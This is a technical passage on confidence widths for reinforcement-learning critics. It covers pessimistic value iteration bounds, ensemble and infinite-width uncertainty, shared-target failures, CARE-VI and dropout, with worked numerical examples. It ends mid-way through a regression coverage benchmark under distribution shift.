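Zhang could tune a separate threshold for each ensemble because he had a reference policy for comparison. A theorem has to set the width's scale in advance, from the dataset and assumptions about the environment. Such theorems exist for simple critics, and the most influential one concerns offline learning.

### The requirement on the width

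Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At each step it already has an estimate V̂ of the value of every possible next state. The exact Bellman update would be

(BV̂)(s, a) = E[ r + V̂(s′) ],

but the algorithm has to estimate this average from the data. Write B̂V̂ for the estimate. Jin and colleagues call a width Γ a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

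| (B̂V̂)(s, a) − (BV̂)(s, a) | ≤ Γ(s, a) for every state, action and step.

Γ already includes the multiplier, so it corresponds to βw in the earlier notation. The bound holds for every state-action pair, which is a much stronger guarantee than the average coverage, such as 95%, that conformal prediction gives. It therefore holds even at the pairs whose values the critic overestimates most, which a policy may favor.

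The requirement is weaker in another respect, because it concerns only the error of one update, with V̂ taken as given. It does not directly cover errors in V̂ itself, which accumulate over the remaining steps.

If the algorithm keeps its estimates between 0 and H, the very large width Γ = H trivially meets the definition, but the resulting guarantee is useless.

### Why such a width limits the policy's loss

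An agent must choose between two actions. Action A is worth 10, and the critic estimates 9.2 with a width of 1. Action B is worth 7, but a few lucky rewards have led the critic to estimate 11, with a width of 5. Both intervals contain the true values. An agent that picks the action with the higher estimate chooses B and gets 3 less than it would from A. A cautious agent compares the lower bounds, which are 8.2 for A and 6 for B, and chooses A.

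The same reasoning limits the agent's loss in general. Because A's interval contains its true value, its lower bound is at least 10 − 2 × 1 = 8. The action the agent picks has a lower bound at least as high as A's, and is worth at least that lower bound. The agent therefore loses at most 2, twice the width of the best action, whatever B's width is.

For H steps, the algorithm sets Q̂ = B̂V̂ − Γ, clips the result to the range of possible returns, and takes the action with the highest Q̂. That action's Q̂ becomes the V̂ for the step before. The proof then goes as follows:

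1. Define ι(s, a) = (BV̂)(s, a) − Q̂(s, a), the amount by which Q̂ falls short of the exact update. The estimate B̂V̂ is within Γ of the exact update, so after the subtraction of Γ, ι lies between 0 and 2Γ.
2. Write π̂ for the learned policy and π* for the best one. The loss of π̂ is exactly −Σ E_π̂[ι] + Σ E_π*[ι] + Σ E_π*[ Q̂(s, π*) − Q̂(s, π̂) ], where each sum runs over the H steps.
3. The first term is at most zero because ι is never negative. The third is at most zero because π̂ always takes the action with the highest Q̂.
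4. Only the second term can be positive, and ι ≤ 2Γ limits it.

The result is

loss ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π*[ Γ(sₕ, aₕ) ].

If the width is too small, the first term is the main risk. Jin and colleagues call it spurious correlation, because the policy and the critic's errors come from the same dataset, and the policy favours actions that by chance look better in the data than they are. To remove this term, the lower bound must hold at every state and action the learned policy reaches. These aren't known in advance, so the definition requires coverage everywhere.

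The same backward argument shows that Q̂ never exceeds the true value of the learned policy. It may be lower by up to the sum of 2Γ over the current step and the later steps on that policy's path. If Γ is 0.5 at each of ten steps, the true value could be up to 10 higher. An interval for the value therefore has to add up the widths over all these steps, rather than use Γ at the current step alone.

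### The linear width

Jin and colleagues find a width that meets the definition in linear Markov decision processes. In these processes, each state-action pair has a known vector φ(s, a) of d features, and both the expected reward and the probability of each next state are linear in those features. The exact Bellman update of any V̂ is therefore also linear in φ. A linear regression on φ can represent this update exactly, so its only error is in the estimated weights.

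For each step, form the regularised sum of feature products over the data, Λ = Σ φφᵀ + λI. The width is

Γ(s, a) = β · √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ).

Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and all 99 data points have the features (1, 0). Then Λ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An action with features (0, 1) has width β, and one with features (0.6, 0.8) has width 0.80β. But an action that nobody has tried has width only 0.1β if its features are (1, 0), because the width depends on an action only through its features.

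In the tabular case, every state-action pair has a feature of its own. The matrix Λ then just holds the counts, and the width for a pair seen N times is β/√(N + λ). With λ = 1, a pair seen 99 times has width 0.1β and an unseen pair has width β. If the environment is deterministic and the data contain each of the ten steps of the best path 99 times, the loss is at most 2β. If one of those steps never appears, the limit rises to 3.8β. Bad actions off the path can be as rare in the data as one likes without changing either figure. (The guarantee that Viel and colleagues prove for imitation learning is also for the tabular case.)

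The difficulty is β. The theorem sets λ = 1 and

β = c · dH · √log(2dHK/ξ),

where K is the number of episodes and c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Take 50 state-action pairs, ten steps, 1,000 episodes and a failure probability of 5%. Then β is about 2,050c. If c were 1, a pair seen 99 times would have a width of about 205, although no return can exceed 10. Getting the width down to 1 would take more than four million visits. Jin and colleagues show that using separate episodes for each step replaces d with √d, which would make β about seven times smaller here, but each step would then have only a tenth of the data.

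Only some of this looseness comes from the analysis. Jin and colleagues construct problems on which every algorithm's loss is, on average, at least a fixed fraction of the summed √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the best path. So the square root has roughly the right form, but the right size for the factor β in front of it remains uncertain. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), which applies these ideas to sequences of treatment decisions, reports a toy example in which pessimistic value iteration was highly sensitive to the constant that scales its width. In practice, one can keep the square root and tune β, which preserves the ranking of the widths but loses the guarantee.

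### When an ensemble reproduces the linear width

A deep critic has no fixed φ from which to compute Λ. In *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that the disagreement of an ensemble estimates the same width. Their proof is for Bayesian linear regression. If the regression targets equal θᵀφ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the prior on the weights θ is Gaussian with covariance I/λ, then the posterior covariance of θ is Λ⁻¹. The posterior standard deviation of the prediction θᵀφ is therefore √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is the linear width with β = 1.

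Getting an ensemble to have this spread takes some care. In the linear case, it is enough to give each member i its own random noise εᵢₖ, with variance 1, on every target yₖ, and its own random weight vector θ̃ᵢ, drawn from the prior. The member then minimises

Σₖ ( φₖᵀθ − yₖ − εᵢₖ )² + λ ‖ θ − θ̃ᵢ ‖².

The solution is θᵢ = Λ⁻¹ [ Σₖ φₖ(yₖ + εᵢₖ) + λθ̃ᵢ ]. Its covariance over the random draws is Λ⁻¹(Σφφᵀ + λI)Λ⁻¹, which equals Λ⁻¹. For a pair seen 99 times, with λ = 1, each member averages 99 noisy targets and one draw from the prior. The predictions therefore have a variance of 100/100² and a standard deviation of 0.1, as required.

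Different initial weights can't replace this noise, just as they couldn't replace masks. With the regulariser, all members reach the same solution wherever they start, so the width is zero everywhere. Without it, the width is zero both for a pair seen once and for a pair seen 99 times, whereas the linear widths would be 0.71β and 0.1β.

Bai and colleagues cite earlier work to connect the ensemble to the posterior. Their algorithm trains ten critics on the same batches. Its listed steps add no noise to the targets, although one variant includes randomized priors. The proof also treats the value of the next state as fixed, while each critic in the algorithm bootstraps from its own prediction, so the ensemble's spread also includes disagreement about later steps.

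In the linear theory, the regulariser λI keeps the estimates reasonable on state-action pairs that aren't in the data. Bai and colleagues found that the equivalent penalty on a deep network's weights didn't control its values on such pairs, so they also train the critics on states from the dataset paired with actions from the current policy. The target for each pair is the critic's own prediction minus a multiple of the ensemble's spread.

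They prove that such points can replace the regulariser in the linear case if each target is the exact Bellman update for its state-action pair. They acknowledge that nobody can obtain these targets in practice. Inexact targets are a problem because the invented points count as data and so narrow the width. Suppose a pair is missing from the dataset and the algorithm adds ten points for it, each with a target that is 3 too high. The theoretical width falls from β to 0.32β, as if the agent had tried the action ten times, but the estimate is now 3 too high.

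The multipliers were also tuned, not derived from the theorem, which requires a β that grows in proportion to the episode length and the square root of d. Bai and colleagues set the multiplier to 0.01 for the penalty on real data, after finding that values between 0.0001 and 0.01 worked best, and lowered the multiplier for the penalty on invented data from 5 to 0.2 during training. The units aren't strictly comparable with those of the theorem's β. In a simulated walking task, the widths were smallest for the dataset's own actions, slightly larger after a little added noise, and large for random actions. This is decent evidence that the widths detect unfamiliar actions, but that is a weaker property than covering the error.

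*Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for ensembles of Bayesian neural networks, again assuming a linear Markov decision process. The paper notes that the method can be readily applied to deep networks, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Provable actor-critics

*Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) proves a bound for an algorithm that, unlike that of Jin and colleagues, has an actor. For each policy the actor proposes, the critic returns the lowest value that the policy has in any environment that is statistically plausible given the data. The actor then looks for the policy with the highest such value.

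The critic shifts the regression weights, within a limit set by the same kind of matrix as Λ, instead of subtracting a width at each state-action pair. For one feature vector φ, the lowest prediction such a shift can produce is φᵀθ̂ − β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where θ̂ is the fitted weight vector. This is the fitted prediction minus the linear width. For several actions together, a single shift is less severe than separate widths. For example, suppose a policy picks each of two untried actions half the time, their features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and Λ = I. Subtracting separate widths lowers the policy's value by β, while a single shift lowers it by at most 0.71β.

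Shifting the weights also allows weaker assumptions because it keeps the value function linear, whereas subtracting a square root makes it non-linear and so complicates the next Bellman update. Zanette and colleagues therefore assume only that, for any policy the actor might use, the Bellman update of a linear value function is close to linear. This is strictly weaker than assuming a linear Markov decision process, where the update of every function has to be linear.

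The weaker assumption that the true value of every policy is linear in the features is not enough. Zanette and colleagues cite earlier results showing that, under this assumption alone, there are problems where any method needs exponentially many samples to beat a random policy. A critic that could represent every true value perfectly may therefore still be impossible to train reliably, which weakens the argument that a large enough network removes concerns about the model class.

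### Infinitely wide networks

As a neural network's hidden layers get wider, each weight moves less during training. In the limit of infinite width, with a suitable scaling, the network behaves like a linear model with a fixed, possibly infinite, set of features. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how strongly a training step on input x′ changes the prediction at x, and in this limit it stays constant throughout training.

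Jin and colleagues extend their bound to kernels, so an infinitely wide critic could in principle have a valid confidence width. This requires every Bellman update to stay within a bounded set of functions that the kernel can represent, and for some kernels the required β grows as a power of the number of episodes. However, their width is computed from its own formula, not from the variance of an ensemble.

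For the ensemble, the main result is in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*. It derives what an infinitely wide critic converges to when it learns from its own bootstrapped targets. Let X be the state-action pairs in the data, X′ the pairs that follow them, and r the rewards. Over the random initial weights, the prediction at x is Gaussian with mean

Θ_xX ( Θ_XX − γΘ_X′X )⁻¹ r.

The variance also has an explicit formula, and it is the variance of an infinite ensemble of critics trained independently, each with its own targets. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) shows that lower bounds can become optimistic when the ensemble members share targets.

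The paper then gets the same variance without an ensemble. Like random network distillation, the method compares a trained network u with a fixed random network g, but it trains u by temporal differences on an artificial reward,

r_g = g(s, a) − γ · g(s′, a′).

With this reward, g is exactly the value function, so u can recover it wherever the data follow the policy far enough. Both networks also take a description of the policy as an input. Suppose γ is 0.9 and, in the third state of a chain, the policy will take an action that the data don't contain. If g is 2 there and the untrained u is −1, the error is 3. In the second state, training makes u equal to r_g plus 0.9 times its own prediction for the third, which leaves an error of 2.7, and in the first state the error is 2.43. The first two states are in the data and have zero training loss, but their widths are still large because they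 include errors at later steps of the policy.

In the infinite-width limit, half the expected squared error of u equals the variance of the ensemble. With M output heads, the average of the halved squared errors has the same distribution as the sample variance of M + 1 separate critics. This distribution is a scaled chi-squared, so small ensembles are noisy even under ideal conditions. The estimated standard deviation has a 9% chance of being less than half its true value with five critics, and a 38% chance with two.

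These results concern how closely one width matches another, not whether the ensemble's variance covers the critic's error. The formulas give reason to doubt that it does, because the rewards appear in the mean but not in the variance. If all rewards were ten times larger, the critics' average error would also be ten times larger but the width would be the same, so no fixed β can give the same coverage in both cases.

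Noise in the rewards is also a problem, because infinitely wide critics trained to convergence fit it exactly. If the coin-flip action ends the episode and the agent's only try gave a reward of 14, the ensemble has zero width and an error of 7. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* says the exact relationship between ensemble variance and provable bounds like the linear width is an open question.

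The paper's experiment is a more modest test, since good performance only requires widths that rank the tasks sensibly. An agent in a grid world has to open a door of a given colour, after learning from data in which the demonstrator systematically fails at some of the tasks. The agent may first reject the colours for which its width is largest. On the largest grids, the new method earned an average return of 6.72, compared with 6.53 for an ensemble of 35 critics and 3.39 for random rejection.

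### Where a trained critic departs from the proofs

| Assumption | Results that use it | What a deep critic does instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed features or a fixed kernel | All of the concrete widths above | Learns its features during training |
| Bellman updates stay within the model class | The linear and kernel bounds, including the actor-critic | Nobody can check this on pairs outside the data |
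| Noise of known scale | The match between posterior and linear width | Learns from targets whose noise varies by state and changes over time |
| Independent members | The match between an ensemble's spread and the linear width, and the infinite-width variance | Often shares data, targets or layers between members |
| Training reaches the exact solution | The regression and infinite-width formulas | Stops after a set number of steps, with moving targets |
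| Infinite width | The match between universal value-function uncertainties and an ensemble | Has finite layers |
| Data come from the environment in which the agent will act | The bounds on the policy's loss | May face a changed environment |

The noise scale is easy to overlook, but an ensemble that assumes too little noise gives intervals that are too narrow. Suppose an agent has tried the coin-flip action 99 times. An ensemble built for noise of variance 1 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its two-standard-deviation interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.2. But the action's rewards have a standard deviation of 7, so the interval contains the true value less than a quarter of the time. The theorem of Jin and colleagues avoids this problem by including the largest possible return in β, which is one reason its β is so large.

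Jin and colleagues' theorem allows the learned policy to differ from the one that collected the data. The data can come from any policy, or even from someone who chooses the actions adversarially, and it doesn't have to cover the whole environment. A valid width therefore still covers the error when the learned policy goes somewhere new. The theorem doesn't apply if the environment itself changes, and 99 visits made before the change still give a width of 0.1β.

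Learned features are probably the most serious departure from the proofs' conditions, because they can also remove the protection against new states. If a driving critic is trained only on dry roads, its last hidden layer might give an icy road nearly the same features as a dry one. A linear width computed from those features would then be about as small on ice as on the roads in the data. The linear theory would justify this width because it assumes that state-action pairs with the same features have the same value. But here the features are similar because the training data gave the network no reason to separate the two roads, so their values may still differ.

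## Constructed cases in which widths fail

If one critic learns to treat an icy road like a dry one, other critics trained on the same dry roads will probably make the same mistake, and a width based on their disagreement will then be too narrow. Such failures are easiest to study in constructed cases. Whoever builds the case chooses the true values, so it shows exactly what goes wrong and which remedies could help, though not how often widths fail in practice.

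### Errors that all the critics share

The error of critic k at a state-action pair has two parts:

Qₖ(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) = b(s, a) + uₖ(s, a).

Every critic has the same common error b, plus an individual error uₖ that differs between critics and averages zero. Subtracting one critic's prediction from another's cancels b, so a width based on disagreement can reflect only the uₖ. The five critics that rated an action at about 10 when it was worth 7 had a b of 3.

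In a large ensemble the individual errors average out, which leaves the mean prediction with an error of b. The width is σ_u, the standard deviation of the individual errors. At β = 2 the interval therefore contains the true value only if b is no larger than 2σ_u in either direction. If b is Gaussian across state-action pairs, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_b, then

coverage = P( |Z| ≤ 2σ_u/σ_b ), where Z is a standard Gaussian variable.

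| σ_b/σ_u | Correlation between two critics' errors | Coverage at β = 2 | β needed for 95% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 95% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 68% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 50% | 5.9 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 31% | 9.8 |

If the standard deviation of the common error is three times that of the individual errors, a nominal 95% interval covers about half of cases. Even the 95% coverage in the first row is a coincidence, because no constraint relates σ_b to σ_u. With no common error, the mean of 100 critics would have an error with a standard deviation of σ_u/10, and the interval would be ten times as wide as necessary.

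A larger β can restore the coverage, but the right value depends on σ_b/σ_u, which may change. If the ratio is 1 on the training data and 3 on the pairs that a new policy visits, a β of 2 will suit the training data but cover only half the cases under the new policy.

Poor coverage doesn't always make the agent choose badly. If b were +5 at every action, most of the intervals might miss the true values, but the agent would still choose the same actions, because bad choices come from differences in b between actions.

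*CARE-VI* tries to allow for the part of the error that disagreement misses. Its method, also called CARE-VI, changes how an actor-critic algorithm builds its targets. At each next state it draws M candidate actions, and two critics rank them by their mean prediction minus a multiple of the gap between them. CARE-VI then cuts the list to the leading few, but only if the top candidate's score beats that of the first excluded one by more than

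√2 · z · √( (d₁² + dⱼ²)/4 + 2ε² ), with z = √( 2 ln(2M/δ) ).

Here d₁ is the gap between the critics at the top candidate, dⱼ is the largest gap at any candidate down to the first excluded one, δ is a failure probability, and ε is a fixed floor. Without the floor, the threshold would be zero whenever the two critics agreed exactly, and CARE-VI would treat any lead as real. With ε = 0.05, ten candidates and δ = 5%, the lead must exceed 0.35 even if the critics agree exactly.

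The evidence for the floor is narrow. *CARE-VI* checks it on artificial Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, including a version in which the two critics share a fluctuation. The floor passed all 12 tail checks and all 260 moment checks, but none of these involved a trained critic. In the paper's main experiments, on simulated robots with average returns in the thousands, a critic's errors are probably much larger than 0.05.

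The floor also covers only random fluctuations around the critics' average score over repeated training. If training pushed both critics 3 too high every time, that average would also be 3 too high, and the guarantee would still hold. A second theorem in the paper allows for such a bias but assumes a bound on it.

CARE-VI had the highest mean return in all twelve combinations of three base algorithms and four robots, with three runs of each. Replacing its ranking and screening with a simpler rule lowered returns by 4.4% on average. The simpler rule removes both the disagreement penalty and the adjustable list length, so the comparison doesn't show whether the floor matters.

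### Cautious targets that all the critics share

Bootstrapping can hide errors even when the critics disagree in the right places. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example, in which a deterministic environment moves from state s₁ to s₂ without a reward. Suppose the agent's uncertainty about the value of s₂ correctly has a standard deviation of 5. Leaving discounting aside, s₁ has the same value, so its uncertainty should also be 5. Now treat the prediction X at s₁ and its target Y as independent random variables, and train X to minimise

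E[ (X − Y)² ] = (μ_X − μ_Y)² + σ_X² + σ_Y².

The minimum is at σ_X = 0, so the uncertainty at s₁ disappears. An ensemble has the same problem if all its members fit one shared target, because they then all predict the same number at s₁. If each member instead learns from its own prediction at s₂, the disagreement of 5 carries over to s₁.

Many algorithms train all their critics on the same cautious target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum show in *Why So Pessimistic?* that subtracting the width in such a target can turn the intended penalty into a bonus.

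Their theorem is for infinitely wide critics that differ only in their initial weights. Let r be the rewards in the dataset, and let the "next pairs" be the state-action pairs that follow its transitions under the policy. The proof uses a matrix C and a vector A. An entry of C gives how much the prediction at one next pair rises when the target of one transition rises by 1. The entries of A are the ensemble's standard deviations at the next pairs, so they are never negative. Training then works as follows:

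1. All the critics fit the same targets y exactly. Their mean prediction at the next pairs is Cy and their lower bound is Cy − A.
2. The next round's targets are r + γ(Cy − A).
3. Over many rounds, the lower bound approaches (I + γC + γ²C² + …)Cr − (I + γC + γ²C² + …)A.

The first term is the unpenalized estimate, and the second is the penalty. A has no negative entries, but C can have some, because raising a prediction in one place may lower it in another. For example, a straight line through the points (0, y₀) and (1, y₁) predicts 2y₁ − y₀ at 2, so raising y₀ by 1 lowers that prediction by 1.

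A case with two transitions and γ = 0.9 shows how the penalty changes sign. Suppose the critics' standard deviation is 1 at the pair after the first transition and 3 at the pair after the second. Caution lowers the second transition's target by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Suppose also that the prediction at the pair after the first transition falls by 1 whenever that target rises by 1, and that all other entries of C are zero. Lowering the target then raises the prediction by 2.7. Subtracting the width of 1 leaves a lower bound 1.7 higher than the estimate without caution.

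With independent targets, each critic's own deviation at the second pair would carry over to the first and add to the disagreement there. If the two sources are uncorrelated, the standard deviation at the first pair would be √(1² + 2.7²), or about 2.9, and the lower bound would be that far below the mean. In general, the penalty under independent targets is a standard deviation, so it can't be negative.

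This result is about the sign of the penalty, not coverage. A lower bound from independent targets never exceeds the ensemble's mean, but it may exceed the true value if the critics share an error.

Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear critics on random data to see whether the sign change needs a carefully chosen example. Each run had 25 transitions, with 30-dimensional states and actions and γ = 0.5. The shared target produced a bonus for at least one state-action pair in 221 of 1,000 runs, so 22% is not the share of penalties that had the wrong sign. They discarded runs in which training might diverge but didn't report how many, so the share among the remaining runs may be higher.

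In another constructed environment, shared targets did no visible harm. The state is a position between −1 and 1, the policy always moves 0.1 to the right, and the agent earns a reward near the right-hand end. Ghasemipour and colleagues removed the data from the middle third. The confidence width should be small to the right of this gap and large to its left, because a policy starting on the left still has to cross it. An ensemble of 64 small networks with independent targets showed this pattern, but shared cautious targets also seemed to approximate its lower bound well. In a further test, the pattern faded as the networks grew towards the infinite network width that the theorem assumes, but it survived under a different scaling that lets wide networks learn features.

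### The MSG algorithm and its experiments

Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), an offline learning algorithm by Ghasemipour and colleagues, gives each critic a separate network and its own target, r + γQᵢ(s′, a′). It uses the width w only to train the policy, on Q̄ + βw with a negative β, usually −4 or −8. An optional term in the critics' loss, with weight α, raises the values of actions in the dataset and lowers those of the policy's actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this term can be necessary when the data come only from an expert. They believe that critics with no examples of bad actions can't predict those actions' values accurately, however many critics there are.

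MSG was tested on tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze and gets a reward only near the goal. The data contain paths between many other points, so the agent has to combine parts of different paths. The table gives average scores out of 100, using the best β and α for each task. IQL (implicit Q-learning) was the strongest earlier method.

| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG with 4 critics | MSG with 64 critics |
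| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium, "play" | 71.2 | 83.0 ± 7.1 | 89.6 ± 2.2 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 70.0 | 83.0 ± 6.2 | 88.6 ± 2.6 |
| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 ± 14.7 | 72.6 ± 7.0 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 ± 9.6 | 71.4 ± 12.2 |

Ghasemipour and colleagues then changed two lines of code so that the critics shared a cautious target. Neither the shared mean minus the width nor the shared minimum solved the mazes with either 4 or 64 critics. On easier running and hopping tasks with 4 critics, the shared mean minus the width did worse than a single critic, while the shared minimum matched MSG. With 64 critics, the shared minimum did much worse on 7 of the 12 datasets, but MSG's results didn't change.

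This is strong evidence that independent targets work better in MSG, though most of these comparisons used only two runs per setting. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation, because the shared version also puts the penalty into every target, where it can accumulate over the episode, and its agents may have failed because they were too cautious. Similarly, going from 4 critics to 64 more than doubles the multiplier implied by the minimum. We can't tell from the returns whether the penalties had the wrong sign or were too large.

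Training with 64 separate networks ran at 0.11 times the speed of a single critic, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three kinds of ensemble that need less computation, all with independent targets. One puts separate output heads on a shared network and ran at 0.88 times the speed of a single critic. Another feeds several copies of the input through one network, and the third gives each member its own small adjustment to shared weights. All three were competitive on the easier tasks but failed in the mazes for most settings of β and α. Members that share most of their weights probably share more of their errors, which would explain the failure, but the experiments didn't measure those errors.

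### Choosing the action with the highest estimate

A simple case shows how much coverage can drop when an agent picks the action with the largest prediction. Suppose 20 actions are all worth 10. The critic's errors are independent Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 1, and the width is also 1, so with β = 1.96 each interval has 95% coverage.

The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The interval at that action misses if the estimate is above 11.96, which happens whenever any of the 20 errors exceeds 1.96. Each error stays below that limit with probability 0.975, so the coverage at the chosen action is

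0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The interval would also miss if all 20 estimates were below 8.04, but the chance of that is negligible, so practically every miss is an overestimate. The chosen estimate is on average 1.87 too high. Coverage would be 88% with 5 actions and 8% with 100.

Choosing by the lower confidence bound doesn't help here. Since all the actions are worth 10, the highest of the 20 lower bounds is too high whenever any of them is. This happens 40% of the time, even if the widths differ between actions.

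The example is severe because the actions are equally good and the errors are independent. If one action were worth 20 and the others 10, the agent would almost always choose the better one, and coverage at that action would stay at 95%. Coverage would also stay at 95% if the error were identical at all 20 actions, because it couldn't affect the choice. A real critic's errors are usually similar for similar actions, so a policy that searches a continuous range chooses among fewer independent errors than there are actions, though it is hard to say how many fewer.

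One remedy is to widen the intervals until they hold at all the actions at once. In the example, β = 2.8 would restore 95% coverage at the chosen action. *CARE-VI* uses a union bound, which adds up the intervals' failure probabilities and so doesn't need independent errors. For 20 candidates, one reference action and three critics, a total failure probability of 5% requires a multiplier of about 4.0, plus the assumed bound on each critic's bias.

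Another remedy is to value the chosen action with a critic that was not used to choose it. *CARE-VI* tests this on three made-up critics. The true value of action a is 1 − a², so the best action is 0. The first critic overrates actions near 0.55 by up to 0.45, and the second by up to 0.225. The third overrates actions near −0.55 by up to 0.12. All three also have independent Gaussian noise. At each of 120 steps, the agent draws 64 random actions and takes the one the first critic rates highest. Each step's value error is added to 0.98 times the total so far, which imitates bootstrapping.

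When the first critic also supplied the value, the total became positive and stayed positive. An error of 0.45 at every step would build up towards 22.5. When the third critic supplied the value, the total stayed near zero, although the agent took the same actions in both cases.

To improve the choice of action as well, the agent can rank actions by the mean of the first two critics minus their gap. The action 0.55 is worth 0.70, but without noise the two critics predict 1.15 and 0.92. Their mean is 1.04 and their gap is 0.23, so the action scores 0.81 and ranks below the best action, which scores 1. If both critics overrated it by 0.45, however, the gap would be zero, and the action would score 1.15 and rank first.

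In this test, the third critic's errors are independent by design. In the full CARE-VI algorithm, all three critics learn from the same stored data and targets, so the third may well share the errors it is meant to detect.

### Dropout and the amount of data

Monte Carlo dropout has a different problem, which is that its width does not necessarily shrink as data accumulate. Ian Osband argued this in a 2016 workshop paper, and *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2020) corrects and extends his derivation.

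They consider a network that simply adds up K weights, each of which dropout switches off with probability p. Training brings all the weights to the same value v, so the output has mean vK(1 − p) and variance v²Kp(1 − p). If the average target is ȳ, training minimises the squared distance between the mean output and ȳ, plus the variance. The result is

v = ȳ / ( K(1 − p) + p )

w² = K · p(1 − p) · ȳ² / ( K(1 − p) + p )².

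The correct standard error of an average is σ/√n, where n is the number of targets and σ is their standard deviation, but the formula for dropout's width w contains neither. With K = 500, p = 0.5 and ȳ = 10, w is 0.45. If σ is 10, the correct width after four targets is 5, so w is 11 times too small. After 3,200 targets the correct width is 0.18, so w is 2.5 times too large.

Verdoja and Kyrki trained this network on 3,200 targets with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of either 1 or 10. The correct variance for the average is 100 times larger in the noisier dataset, but dropout's variance rose only from 0.214 to 0.249 at p = 0.5, and from 0.058 to 0.076 at p = 0.2.

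The width is also proportional to ȳ. Adding 90 to every return in the example would make the width ten times larger, even though the agent would be no less certain. In a critic, this could make the most highly rated actions look the most uncertain, so an exploration bonus would favour actions that the agent already prefers. Verdoja and Kyrki also found that the width grew with the predicted value and the dropout rate in larger, nonlinear networks. However, the effect depends on the architecture. When the target function was constant but noisy and the network had a bias term in its last layer, the weights went to zero and the bias stored the constant, so the width was zero.

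Adding units also shrinks the width. For large K, w² is approximately ȳ²p/((1 − p)K), so using 100 times as many units divides the width by ten without any new data. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* (2022) proves a more general result, that an optimally trained network with an infinitely wide dropout layer has zero variance on its training set.

In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and his coauthors extend the argument about data to any architecture and any loss. Dropout training minimises an average over the dataset plus a regulariser. Copying every data point 1,000 times doesn't change the average, so the same weights are still optimal and the width stays the same. An agent that had tried the coin-flip action twice and received 0 and 14 would therefore be as confident as one that had received each reward 1,000 times. Osband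 and his coauthors call this result somewhat contrived. It keeps the regulariser fixed, and real datasets don't grow by exact duplication.

The argument still allows dropout widths to depend on the data. The loss includes the variance of the output at the training points, so a given reduction in variance lowers the loss most on inputs that make up a large share of the dataset. Dropout may therefore give familiar inputs smaller widths than unfamiliar ones, even if the overall scale of the widths doesn't depend on the total amount of data.

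The usual reply is to adjust the dropout rate, but a single rate can't suit actions with very different numbers of trials. According to Verdoja and Kyrki, practitioners mostly choose the rate by grid search, although several methods learn it during training. A rate that falls as data accumulate would make the width shrink. In the one-layer network with σ = 1 and ȳ = 10, the width matches σ/√n if the rate p is about 0.56 after four observations and 0.0016 after 3,200. A critic's dataset may contain four trials of one action and 3,200 of another, so the critic would need both rates at once.

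Learning the dropout rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that Concrete Dropout, which learns the rate, improves its approximation as data accumulate, but with no guarantee of how quickly or closely it approaches exact Bayesian inference. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) warns that dropout's masks don't explore the possible weights well enough and that its uncertainty estimates can fail, especially far from the training data.

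## Coverage tests on regression under distribution shift

Constructed cases show how a width can fail, but to find out how often widths fail, researchers have to test them on data that nobody designed to break them. Most of these tests use ordinary regression, in which a network predicts a quantity such as the strength of a concrete mix. The results are relevant to critics because critics are also trained by regression, with the same kinds of network and the same formulas for the width. In ordinary regression, though, the labels are fixed and known, so testers can count how many intervals contain the right answer and can rule out bootstrapped targets as the cause of any misses.

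Regression intervals are harder to compare with a critic's intervals because they usually have to contain a single noisy measurement, while a critic's interval only has to contain an average. Many regression networks therefore also predict a noise variance and add it to the variance from disagreement or dropout.

### Twelve methods at three levels of shift

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. For each dataset they picked a variable that could change once engineers put the model to use, such as the age of the concrete or the air temperature at a power plant. They then tested every method at three levels:

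- **No shift.** Training and test cases are a random split of the same data.
- **Soft shift.** The test cases lean towards one end of the variable but still overlap with the training cases.
- **Hard shift.** On five datasets, all the test cases lie beyond the training range. For example, the model trains on concrete up to 28 days old and predicts the strength of older concrete. On the other two, the inputs overlap but their relation to the answer changes: jet engines develop a fault that was absent from the training data, and an air-quality sensor calibrated before December has to work through the winter.

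For a critic, the first kind of hard shift resembles rating untried actions, and the second resembles a change in the environment.

The ensemble had five networks, and dropout used 100 passes through a single network. Both widths included a learned noise variance, and the intervals used β = 1.96 for a nominal coverage of 95%. The table gives average coverage over the seven datasets for six of the methods. Its last column gives the average full width of the intervals as a share of the target's range.

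| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Interval width, hard shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
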